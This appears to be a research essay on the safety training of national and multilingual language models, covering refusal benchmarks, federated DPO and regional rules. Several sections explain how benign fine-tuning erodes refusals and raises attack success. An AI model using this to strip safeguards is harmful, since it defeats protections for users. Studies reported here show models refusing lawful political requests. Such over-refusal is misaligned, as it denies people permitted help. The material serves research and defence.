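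In December 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced that Kanana Essence 1.5, from the South Korean company Kakao, had scored higher than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Edaily reports that the country's AI safety institute and a technology association also took part. The ministry used its own tools and oversees the national model competition, and both foreign models were from 2024, but the result still suggests that a domestic developer can match foreign models of similar size if it works on safety.

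Testing before release also varies. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported in August that South Korea had no procedure for checking models before launch, although its safety institute had evaluated 42 models after release. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, evaluate every release candidate by hand, can block its release, and give independent testers early access, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). They also test copies with the refusals removed, since anyone who downloads an open model can remove them.

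### Three possible causes

Chae and colleagues tested finished models, so they can't say why the sovereign ones did badly. Testing whether a lack of foreign preference data was the cause would require training the same model twice, once with only local safety data and once with foreign data added, and changing nothing else. Their study includes no pair of models trained this way.

A shortage of safety data is one possible cause, and the one that matters most for localization rules. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) notes a lack of public multilingual refusal datasets and introduces one covering 12 European languages. Thai developers have a similar problem. Nearly half of the prompts in *ThaiSafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety in Thai cultural contexts, are translated from an existing dataset, Do-Not-Answer.

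Localization rules restrict exports of data, but a developer in Bangkok can still download published datasets such as PKU-SafeRLHF. Separate training rules out only the use of unpublished records in other countries, such as an American lab's red-team data. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures in the original reports on the Thai and Nordic models. If the developers of those models did little safety training, access to more foreign data might not have helped them.

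A lack of money is another possible explanation. Bondarenko and colleagues observe that many developers with limited resources cut costs by fine-tuning an existing open model. A small team that spends most of its budget on improving the model's language skills has little left for red-teaming. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral and Alibaba are large, well-funded developers and some of their models had higher attack success rates than Typhoon. Alibaba's large model also did much worse than its small one.

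The remaining possibility is that local fine-tuning damaged existing refusals. Whether this could apply to the Thai and Nordic models depends on which version of Llama3-8B their developers started from. Meta's chat version had safety training that fine-tuning could damage, but the plain pretrained version had little or none. Chae and colleagues mention "continued pretraining from Llama3-8B", which could refer to either version.

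Models entered in South Korea's national competition can't lose inherited refusals in this way. The ministry requires entrants to train from scratch with self-developed architectures, data and training methods, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Because their models don't inherit any refusals, entrants need to supply all of the safety training themselves.

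### How harmless fine-tuning wears refusals away

Fine-tuning can remove refusals even if the new data contains nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples. The success rate of attacks on the model rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell much less, from 68.6% to 55.0%. A developer who checked only general ability could easily miss how much less safe the model had become.

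Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent this. Guo and colleagues trained one copy on 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, which reduced its attack success rate to 0%. Training it on the same 100 harmless examples then raised the rate to 59.6%. Choosing examples that conflicted least with safety training helped somewhat, but the rate still stayed above 50%.

Training a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights delayed the damage, but the original chat model's rate still rose from 2.4% after 100 examples to 44.8% after 5,000. National developers usually need far more than 5,000 examples to teach a model a language, so using an adapter alone probably wouldn't prevent the damage.

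To see what had changed inside the model, Guo and colleagues looked at the scores it gives to possible first words of its answer. They compared the best-scoring word that would begin a refusal with the best-scoring word that would begin a compliant answer:

$$m = \max_{t \in R} z_t - \max_{t \in C} z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the score of word $t$, $R$ is a set of words that open refusals, and $C$ is a set of words that open compliant answers. If "Sorry" scores 12 and "Sure" scores 9, then $m = 3$ and the model is more likely to refuse. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the refusal score still rose as the prompt passed through the model's layers, but the compliance score rose higher, so $m$ became negative.

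The model therefore still represented the request as one to refuse, but something late in the computation overrode this. Guo and colleagues confirmed this by copying the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the difference in $m$ between them. Making a damaged model begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also helped. In one case this cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% with no further training.

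Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical account of why unrelated training reaches the refusals at all. A model has billions of weights, and safety seems to depend on a small number of directions in which those weights can move. Training on maths problems ought to miss these directions almost entirely. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, they argue that it does miss them at first, but that the path of training then bends:

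$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

Training on a new task for time $t$ moves the weights from their safety-trained values $\theta^*$ to $\theta(t) = \theta^* - t\,g + O(t^2)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss at $\theta^*$. Even if the initial direction of training, given by $-t\,g$, avoids the safety-sensitive directions, the $t^2$ term, which comes from the curvature of the loss, may not. Movement in the sensitive directions then grows with $t^2$, and the damage to safety grows with the square of that movement, or $t^4$. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which could explain why refusals seem to collapse suddenly.

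The result applies early in training, and only if the curvature pushes the weights towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues tested related predictions, but not the fourth power itself, on two models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. They measured how far each fine-tuning run moved the weights in the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, more movement generally went with more harmful answers, but with LoRA the pattern wasn't clear.

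### Repairing the refusals without foreign records

A developer fine-tuning a model on a new task can mix in something that protects safety. Springer and colleagues call the fragility of safety training an intrinsic property of fine-tuning that better data curation can't fix, but this seems too pessimistic, because their theorem describes a model trained on the new task alone.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to preserve a model's safety training during later fine-tuning. They gave LLaMA2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data. The attack success rate reached 66.0% after fine-tuning on maths problems, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after classifying film reviews, so the damage depends heavily on the task. When they also replayed a few hundred of the original safety examples during fine-tuning and trained the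 model to reproduce its earlier outputs on them, the rate stayed below 1% on all three tasks. The maths score fell from 24.8% to 22.0%.

A Thai company that fine-tunes an American model may not be able to get the American developer's safety examples, but it might need only as many as a local team could write in a day. Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to 0% with ten safety examples after fine-tuning a model on 100 harmless examples, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000.

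Alssum and colleagues also tested a method that needs no safety records. It penalizes the model when its internal state on the new training data drifts from that of the original safety-trained model. A developer can do this with the original model's weights and local data, so no preference record has to cross a border. Attack success rates were between 2.1% and 4.3%.

When a fifth of the new maths training data was harmful, this method failed and the rate rose to 55.6%. Replaying safety examples kept the rate to 3.5%, but it can also make models refuse more harmless prompts. In a test with 10% harmful data, models trained with replay refused between 9% and 16% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. A national developer would therefore have to screen its local data carefully or accept more needless refusals.

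Guo and colleagues worked mainly in English, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so ten examples might not be enough for a larger model that had just learned Thai. These repairs mostly restore the refusals the original developer chose. They would not teach a model to recognize *jeonse* fraud if its original training had never covered it, and a country that disagreed with the American developer about what to refuse would still need its own preference data.

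## How refusals differ between countries and languages

A model may refuse a request in one country or language and answer it in another because of differences in law, differences in values, or weak coverage of a language. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but protected speech in the United States. Values differ when people disagree about whether an answer is harmful, whatever the law says, as two Brazilian annotators could about the record on abortion pills. Where coverage is weak, the model fails to recognize harm because it handles the language poorly.

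A shared model has reason to respect differences in law and values, though some laws are hard to defend. Differences caused by weak coverage of a language are defects and don't reflect local values, as when a model helps with a scam in Thai because it doesn't know the slang.

Localization rules make these causes harder to tell apart. A foreign developer who can't read the local records has to test models from outside to work out why annotators chose as they did.

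### BabelSafe: national rules as a safety test

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 17 regulatory sources in 13 countries. It has 13 language settings, counting Canadian French separately. Five sources are Chinese. The EU AI Act is the only source for Dutch, German, Italian and Spanish, and several of the other sources are drafts or guidelines rather than binding law.

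Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 read each source in its original language, one article at a time, extract rules and group them into categories. For each rule, a language model wrote requests that would break it, then edited each one slightly to create a harmless version. The researchers then disguised the rule-breaking requests as ordinary professional or bureaucratic ones, and added harmless requests that mention the same forbidden things. They also made a set with added text designed to fool a classifier. Five language models labelled the results, and the researchers kept only items on which at least four agreed. This left 51,000 items, 20,000 of them for testing.

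Zhao and colleagues tested safety classifiers rather than chat models. A classifier labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe, and a developer can run one alongside a chat model to block whatever it flags. They compared 11 existing classifiers with two of their own, called BabelGuard. The main score, F1, combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that really are unsafe) with recall $R$ (the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags):

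$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A perfect classifier scores 1. The table shows five of the 13 classifiers, including BabelGuard-7B both with and without the relevant rule in its input.

| Classifier | Rule supplied? | F1, plain requests | F1, disguised requests | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | No | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | No | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0% |
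| PolyGuard-Qwen | No | 0.71 | 0.34 | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Yes | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0% |
| BabelGuard-7B | No | 0.95 | 0.88 | 18% |
| BabelGuard-7B | Yes | 0.97 | 0.90 | 19% |

The classifiers may have scored low because they lacked the relevant rules, not because they handled the languages poorly. Llama Guard wasn't given the article of the AI Act that a request broke, while gpt-oss-safeguard was. BabelGuard-7B did well without the rule because it had trained on 31,000 BabelSafe examples, but it also flagged nearly a fifth of the harmless look-alikes, which would mean a lot of over-refusal in a working product.

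Zhao and colleagues report results by language only for BabelGuard-7B, and the differences are small. On disguised requests, F1 ranges from 0.88 in French to 0.93 in Portuguese. On model answers, which are harder to judge, it ranges from 0.62 in German to 0.68 in French and Spanish. This suggests that enough local training data can give even coverage across these languages, but all of them are widely used. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier results from the MultiJail benchmark, where unsafe answers were more common in languages with fewer resources.

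BabelSafe is a poor guide to which requests are illegal in only one country. Many of its rules cover what companies must do when they build AI systems, such as keeping records or arranging human oversight, and have little to do with what most people ask a chatbot. Some differences between countries also come from how the rules were extracted. The same AI Act produced 41 rules in 10 categories in Dutch, but 45 rules in 13 categories in Italian.

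### Political refusals by Chinese and American models

The evidence of a legal difference is clearer for political speech. China's 2023 measures on generative AI ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Companies whose services could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the mandatory registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

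Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general tendency to refuse can't fully explain it.

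ChatGLM was the only one of the four Chinese models released before the 2023 measures took effect, which fits the idea that regulation caused the refusals. But ChatGLM also has academic origins, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown a cause. Most of the models they studied date from 2023, and the newest from 2025.

A more recent experiment isolates the effect of the country where a request is set. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 political requests in sets of three that were identical except for the city names and the word for the government. One version was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in a fictional place. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The table gives the share of English-language requests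 that each group refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave a detailed plan to a user who wanted to organize a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but it declined when the cities were Chinese and pointed to official channels.

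The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organizing people. They refused 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion and 59.7% of those that would help to mobilize others. The increase was similar for pro-government requests, from 23.6% to 53.7%. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors removed calls to collective action more readily than criticism.

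Weak coverage doesn't explain these refusals. Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the requests rather than answer them. Three of the four always complied, and they correctly labelled 95.2% of the purely critical requests as not mobilizing anyone. Yet in the main experiment the Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticized a government without organizing anything. Asking a model to classify a request it has refused is a simple way to tell whether the refusal comes from a policy or from misunderstanding the request, and a foreign developer can do it without seeing any local records.

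Law may not fully explain the refusals either. All the requests concerned lawful, nonviolent activity, so refusing them counts as over-refusal by the usual definition. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may err towards refusal because the penalty for refusing too little is worse, though the researchers can't rule out side effects of other safety training or of the training data. A shared model that copied the behaviour of Chinese models could therefore be stricter than Chinese law requires.

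American companies' models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China, even though the companies don't have to follow Chinese speech law at home. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, tested ten commercial models. It asked them to write critical material, such as protest flyers and satirical poems, about the authorities in ten countries. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% about countries that punish it, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*.

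ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet criticizing Donald Trump or King Charles, but not the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. The requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address, where Thai law does not apply. The board could not establish the cause, but suggested that the models may have absorbed biases from their training data or that companies may have weighed their legal risks.

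### The same question in another language

Changing the language of a question can change the form of the refusal more than the amount of help the user gets. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models. The gap in outright refusals between requests set in China and requests set abroad fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20. But evasive answers, which sent the user to official channels or hedged until they were of little use, rose from 2% to 23% of the total. Counting these as refusals widened the gap again, though it remained smaller than in English. Counting only outright refusals would therefore have made the models look much more open in Chinese than they were.

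*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found something similar in nine models that handle both images and text. Across 21,708 trials, the models refused slightly less often in Chinese than in English, but their Chinese answers were 3 to 26 percentage points more likely to adopt the Chinese state's framing, depending on the model. This happened with models from outside China too.

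Training data could cause differences between languages without any decision by the developer. ABC News reports that when American researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it said that China generally isn't considered one. When they asked in Chinese, it said that this depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers found that models built in the United States can pick up foreign governments' positions from text in other languages, but they found no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence the models.

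Some models refuse more in Chinese. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 politically sensitive questions in English, but in Chinese it refused those on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. However, *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, given over 100 prompts, responded with almost the same refusals and official lines in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The chatbots may have had filters that the models in other tests lacked, but the difference in results is a reason not to generalize from one product to another.

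Refusals can also come from ignorance. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures in several languages and found that Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic. Some of these responses counted as refusals only because the model said it didn't know the person. A developer who treated them as evidence of Arab political norms would preserve a gap in the model's knowledge.

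Whether a model refuses is also a poor guide to the quality of the answers it does give. In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published a test of models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. The models gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

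### Human ratings of harm

None of these measurements shows what ordinary people in a country consider harmful. A Chinese model's refusal to help with a petition reflects choices by its developer, and perhaps its government. Local preference data would be better evidence of public opinion, though it may also reflect official rules. BabelSafe's Chinese sources include a security specification for annotating generative AI data. If annotators follow instructions based on it, their labels will partly reflect what they were told to prefer.

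The BabelSafe validation study collected human ratings in all 13 language settings. Ten people judged each of 80 items per language, and 81.6% of their judgments matched the benchmark's labels. For plain requests, agreement ranged from 85.0% in Spanish to 91.5% in Chinese. For model answers, it ranged from 69.5% in Italian to 75.0% in Chinese.

These figures can't be read as differences in values, because each language group judged its own items and annotators had to apply the rule that came with each item, whether or not they agreed with it. Even with the rule fixed, more than a quarter of individual judgments of model answers differed from the label, so a five-point gap between two countries could easily be noise.

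To measure values, researchers would have to show careful translations of the same answers to people in several countries and ask how harmful the answers are, without supplying a rule for judging harm. They would also need enough people per country to separate national differences from ordinary disagreement within each country. The panels behind the Pluralis benchmark are far too small for this.

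*A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards* (2024) tested five models and found that most of their unsafe answers were about sensitive topics specific to the region. These topics determined how the models ranked, so another country's list of sensitive topics could have put a different model first.

### What nearly every country prohibits

A shared model needs a core set of refusals that almost no country would dispute. International treaties are better evidence of what belongs in this set than existing safety benchmarks, because governments have formally agreed to the treaties. The table sorts some common types of request.

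| Request | How countries treat it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Help with making a nerve agent | Nearly all prohibit it | The Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every state has joined, requires members to outlaw making such weapons |
| Sexual images of children | Nearly all prohibit them | A UN protocol with more than 170 parties requires them to make producing and distributing such images a crime |
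| Another person's private data | Many restrict it, with different exceptions | Zhao and colleagues found rules on personal data in sources from Italy, Japan, Brazil and Turkey, among others |
| Denial of the Holocaust | Differently | Germany punishes it, while the US Constitution protects it |
| How to get abortion pills | Differently | France allows them after a remote consultation, while Brazil bans most abortions |
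| A pamphlet attacking the head of state | Differently | The Oversight Board chose five countries that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities and five that don't |

Even the strongest international agreements cover harmful acts more clearly than text about them. Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must outlaw making nerve agents, but the convention doesn't require members to ban chemistry lessons on how these agents affect the body. Developers would still have to decide when an answer gives too much help with a banned act, and people in different countries could disagree about that.

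### One strict policy for everyone

The simplest design is a single model that refuses whatever any participating country prohibits. It would comply with every ban, but over-refusal would grow with each new country. Suppose 13 countries each ban a different 2% of requests, which the other 12 allow. The model would refuse 26% of requests everywhere, including 24% that are lawful in the country where they are made.

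This design is also the easiest to use for censorship, because any government could restrict speech worldwide by passing a law at home. The refusals that the Oversight Board measured are a partial version of this design. A demonstrator in Brisbane may be unable to get help with a flyer about Saudi Arabia, although no Australian law forbids the flyer. In *An Export We Don't Want*, the board objects to this effect of one country's laws on people elsewhere.

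A single policy limited to near-universal refusals would avoid both problems. But the model would then answer requests that are illegal in some places, and a company operating there could be fined or lose its licence.

### A shared core with local adapters

Alternatively, all countries could train a common core on the harms they agree about, and each could add a LoRA adapter, trained on its own preference data, only for users in that country. Brazil's view of the abortion-pill record would then have no effect in France, and the Brazilian records could stay in Brazil.

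Adapters handle weak coverage and differences in values well, since both depend on many small judgments that are hard to write down. They work less well within a divided country, because an adapter trained on everyone's choices has to combine conflicting preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO can then favour a middling answer that no group strongly wants.

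Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so the developers would have to test the core again with each adapter attached. They would also have to choose adapters by the user's location, not language. Otherwise, a Chinese speaker in Taipei or Toronto could get refusals meant for users in Shanghai.

A government could censor a model by requiring local developers to train its adapter on labels that punish political criticism, and nobody could detect this by reading the adapter's weights. If developers trained the shared core on the same labels instead, the labels would affect the model in every country. Liu and colleagues point out that copies of a model keep any restrictions in its weights. A federated project would therefore have to keep political refusals out of the updates it averages, which is difficult if the server has no access to the data behind them.

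### Local rules supplied at run time

A developer can also give the model or a classifier the relevant local laws with each request, instead of training the model on them. These laws are usually public, so no preference data has to cross a border, and the system can apply an amendment as soon as someone edits the text.

Zhao and colleagues withheld a tenth of BabelSafe's rules from BabelGuard-7B's initial training. Supplying the missing rule at run time raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.82 on disguised requests and from 0.42 to 0.59 on model answers. Over-refusal also fell, with the classifier flagging 9% of harmless plain requests instead of 16%. It still missed 28% of the disguised requests that broke the rule. The withheld rules came from the same sources as the rest, so the results don't show how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar country's law.

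Someone also has to select the rules. Zhao and colleagues tested inputs with three to six candidate rules and scores barely fell, but their Chinese set alone has 157 rules. Checking against rules is also slower. BabelGuard-7B takes about 1.5 seconds per item, compared with 0.06 seconds for the smaller BabelGuard, which doesn't use rules.

Run-time rules could be the quickest censorship tool of the three designs. A government could order a company to ban discussion of a protest while it was still going on. A classifier that enforced China's 2023 measures well would block political criticism as efficiently as it blocked fraud, and both would count as safety under BabelSafe. The advantage over an adapter is that outsiders can inspect the restriction if the company publishes its rules. The system could also tell the user which law prevented an answer, instead of giving the kind of evasive reply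 that Liu and colleagues found in Chinese.

### The pluralist case and the human-rights objection

Pluralists argue that a country's people should decide what counts as harmful there. Germany's elected parliament has a better claim to set the limits of speech in Germany than a company in California does. A uniform global policy would still reflect someone's values, most likely those of the developer's home country. This argument for local control is strong where laws come from open debate and courts can strike them down, but much weaker for a law that bans criticism of the government that made it.

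The human-rights objection is that national law doesn't always justify a refusal. The Oversight Board emphasizes that international human rights law protects political criticism and limits how governments may restrict it. On this view, a model that declines to write about the king of Thailand helps enforce a restriction that Thailand should not have imposed. The board wants developers to assess their models' effects on human rights and reduce the harm they find.

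Applying each country's rules only inside that country would partly answer the objection. The demonstrator in Brisbane would get the flyer, and Thai law would no longer limit what Australians can write. The model would still refuse a person in Bangkok. A company could decline to enforce Thai law in Thailand, but it might then have to leave, and its users there might end up with a domestic model that refuses more. Publishing the run-time rules would at least make the company's choice visible, whereas a political restriction trained into an adapter could be mistaken for a local preference.

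## Sharing model updates: federated direct preference optimization

Countries can use federated DPO to train a model to refuse a shared core of requests without pooling their preference data. Each country trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Ye and colleagues proposed the method, which combines DPO with federated averaging, in 2024.

### One round of federated DPO

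Before training starts, every client receives the same instruction-tuned model and keeps a frozen copy as its reference model. Training rounds follow ordinary federated averaging. The server sends out the current LoRA adapter, and each client trains it for several DPO steps on its own records and uploads the result. The server then takes a weighted average of the uploaded adapters.

In Ye and colleagues' safety experiment, five clients held 161,000 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked two clients, and each took ten training steps with 32 records per step.

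Sharing adapters takes little bandwidth. The 4.2 million parameters in their adapter take up about 17 megabytes at four bytes each, so a client that took part in all 100 rounds would upload 1.7 gigabytes. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar estimate that sending a complete 70-billion-parameter model would take 280 gigabytes per round. Their figures for adapters conflict. They say an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has 168 million parameters, or 670 megabytes, but also that it cuts traffic about 2,000-fold, which would leave only 3.5 million parameters. A national data centre could easily handle either adapter size.

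Clients could send even less. *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and Ying, 2026) describes a method in which each client tries a random change to its part of the model and uploads a single bit recording whether people preferred the result. The tests used simulated control tasks, not language models.

### When federated and pooled training are identical

Suppose client $i$ holds $n_i$ of the $n$ records, and $L_i(\theta)$ is the average DPO loss on its records when the adapter has weights $\theta$. The client takes one gradient step on all its records with learning rate $\eta$, and ends with $\theta_i = \theta - \eta \nabla L_i(\theta)$. The server's average is then

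$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,\theta_i = \theta - \eta \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n} \nabla L_i(\theta) = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the average loss over all $n$ records. This is exactly the step that a developer with the pooled data would take.

The result requires every client to take part, use the same learning rate and follow plain gradient descent. With DPO, every client must also use the same reference model, because a record's loss depends on that model as well as on the model in training. Losses computed against different reference models don't add up to the pooled loss.

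### An example: 900 records against 100

Imagine that annotators in one country supply 900 records in which they prefer a refusal, and annotators in another supply 100 in which they prefer an answer. All the records concern the same prompt and the same two responses. Let $u$ be $\beta$ times the gain of the refusal minus the gain of the answer, so that $\sigma(u)$ is the share of people the model predicts will prefer the refusal. The pooled loss and its slope are

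$$L(u) = -0.9 \log \sigma(u) - 0.1 \log \sigma(-u), \qquad L'(u) = \sigma(u) - 0.9$$

Before training, $u = 0$. The slope of the loss is −0.5 on the large country's records and +0.5 on the small country's, which gives a weighted average of −0.4, so training raises $u$ until $\sigma(u) = 0.9$, at $u = \log 9 \approx 2.2$. The loss is then 0.325 and can't go any lower, because no single prediction fits both groups.

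Federated DPO with one exact step per round follows the same path and also settles at 90%. The small country's annotators lose because they are outnumbered, and pooling the data wouldn't help them.

When a model trained with DPO predicts a 90% preference for refusing, its odds of refusing rather than answering are $9^{1/\beta}$ times the reference model's. With $\beta = 0.1$ that is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, so the model would refuse practically always, not 90% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ the odds would rise only ninefold. Training usually stops long before this point, but the example shows that a minority view can almost disappear from a model's behaviour even when the model predicts people's preferences correctly.

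### Several local steps

In practice, clients take several steps per round. If both countries in the example take ten steps, with a learning rate of 1, the shared model settles at about 94% instead of 90%.

DPO steps shrink as a model's predictions approach the recorded preferences. The small country starts each round with a model whose predictions differ sharply from its annotators' preferences, so its first step is large and its later steps are much smaller. Over the round, its copy moves about half as far as it would if every step were as large as the first, while the large country's copy moves four-fifths as far. By the end of a round, the large country's copy predicts a 96% preference for refusal and the small country's copy predicts 13%. This divergence is called client drift.

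The choice of optimizer can widen the gap. Most of the experiments described below use AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Its first step after a restart is therefore nearly the same length whatever the gradient's size. If both countries restarted AdamW every round and took one step, the large country would raise $u$ by $\eta$ and the small country would lower it by $\eta$. The weighted average would rise by $0.8\eta$ every round, and the predicted preference for refusal would climb towards 100%, whereas with AdamW on pooled data that preference would hover around 90%.

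For DPO in particular, Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a limit on how far training can remain from a point where the loss stops falling. When all $N$ clients take part, it is

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=0}^{R-1} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L(\theta^r)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2D}{\eta E R} + \frac{2M\eta\zeta^2}{N} + 8M^2\eta^2 E\kappa^2$$

Here $R$ is the number of rounds, $E$ the number of local steps per round, and $D$ the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. $M$ measures how sharply gradients can change, $\zeta^2$ is the noise from training on small batches, and $\kappa^2$ measures how much the clients' gradients differ from the average. More rounds shrink the first term, and more clients shrink the second. The third comes from client drift, and extra rounds do not reduce it. Halving the learning rate cuts it to a quarter but slows training.

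The formula overstates the gap between federated and pooled training when clients take one exact step per round. The two are then identical, but the drift term is still positive. The proof also assumes a simpler model than a transformer.

Jiang tested federated DPO on DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter language model, using five clients that each held 120 preference pairs. Six local steps per round worked better than three, and three worked much better than one. But the number of rounds was fixed, so the six-step run had six times as much training as the one-step run, and the comparison doesn't show that drift is harmless.

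Jiang also tested training when some clients work from old copies of the shared model, which could happen if a regulator had to clear every adapter before it left the country. Training converged when every client had the latest copy, but stalled when copies were up to five rounds old. Even a delay of up to two rounds did a lot of damage.

### Averaging the two halves of an adapter

A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix $W_0$ to $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two much smaller matrices. Servers commonly average the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately, but the product of the averages is not the average of the products:

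$$\bar{B}\bar{A} = \sum_i p_i B_i A_i - \sum_i p_i (B_i - \bar{B})(A_i - \bar{A})$$

Here $p_i$ is client $i$'s share of the records. Suppose two clients of equal size each adjust one weight. One ends with $B = 3$ and $A = 1$, the other with $B = 1$ and $A = 3$. Each client's update raises the weight by $BA = 3$, but the server averages each factor to 2 and so raises the weight by $2 \times 2 = 4$.

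Averaging $A$ and $B$ separately is correct after one exact step from a shared starting point, because $A$ and $B$ are the weights $\theta$ in the earlier derivation. The mismatch grows as the clients' copies diverge over several steps. Clients could remove it by freezing the same $A$ everywhere and training only $B$, but the adapter would be less flexible.

Small adapters may also have too few independent directions to make one answer more likely and another less likely, as DPO requires. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar raise this possibility but leave it as an open question. The limitation would affect pooled training too.

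### What federated DPO did to refusals

Two studies tested federated DPO on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests. Ye and colleagues started with a model whose developers had deliberately left out safety training. Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, started with Alpaca-7B and compared DPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused.

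| Training | Ye and colleagues, DPO | Spadea and Seneviratne, DPO | Spadea and Seneviratne, KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| One client alone | 31.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Federated averaging | 39.0% | 12.5% | 15.8% |
| FedProx: penalizes clients for leaving the shared model | 19.2% | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| SCAFFOLD: corrects clients' steps for differences in their data | 44.8% | 14.2% | 14.6% |
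| FedAvgM: adds momentum at the server | 42.9% | 8.7% | 12.3% |

In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the averaging method mattered more than whether clients trained alone or together. FedProx did worse than a single client training alone, and the researchers suggest that its penalty slowed learning. But in Spadea and Seneviratne's experiment, FedProx slightly beat plain averaging, while FedAvgM with DPO did worse than the starting model. Neither study gives error ranges, so it would be unwise to choose a method from these rankings.

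Ye and colleagues split their data at random, so the five clients had no systematic differences. A model refused more after training on five clients' data than on one client's, but this is weak evidence about countries that disagree. On a multiple-choice test of harmlessness, the model trained with federated averaging scored 75.9% and the model trained on one client's data scored 74.1%. All the scores on that test are multiples of 1/58, so the two models probably differed by one question.

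Spadea and Seneviratne split their data more realistically, using real chatbot conversations and giving each client data from particular users. KTO led to more refusals than DPO with all seven averaging methods they tried, by 0.4 to 3.7 percentage points. KTO could suit a country whose only records are thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The researchers also moved records between clients at random, so that the good and bad answers to a prompt could end up on different clients. DPO can't use such data because it needs both answers together. KTO still worked, and with plain averaging its refusal rate was 12.7%.

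All these models would still be unsafe to release. Even the best one answered more than half of the harmful requests, though Spadea and Seneviratne trained on ordinary chat rather than safety data. Like Ye and colleagues, they had no model trained on pooled data for comparison, so it remains unclear how much federation reduces refusals.

### Clients that differ without disagreeing

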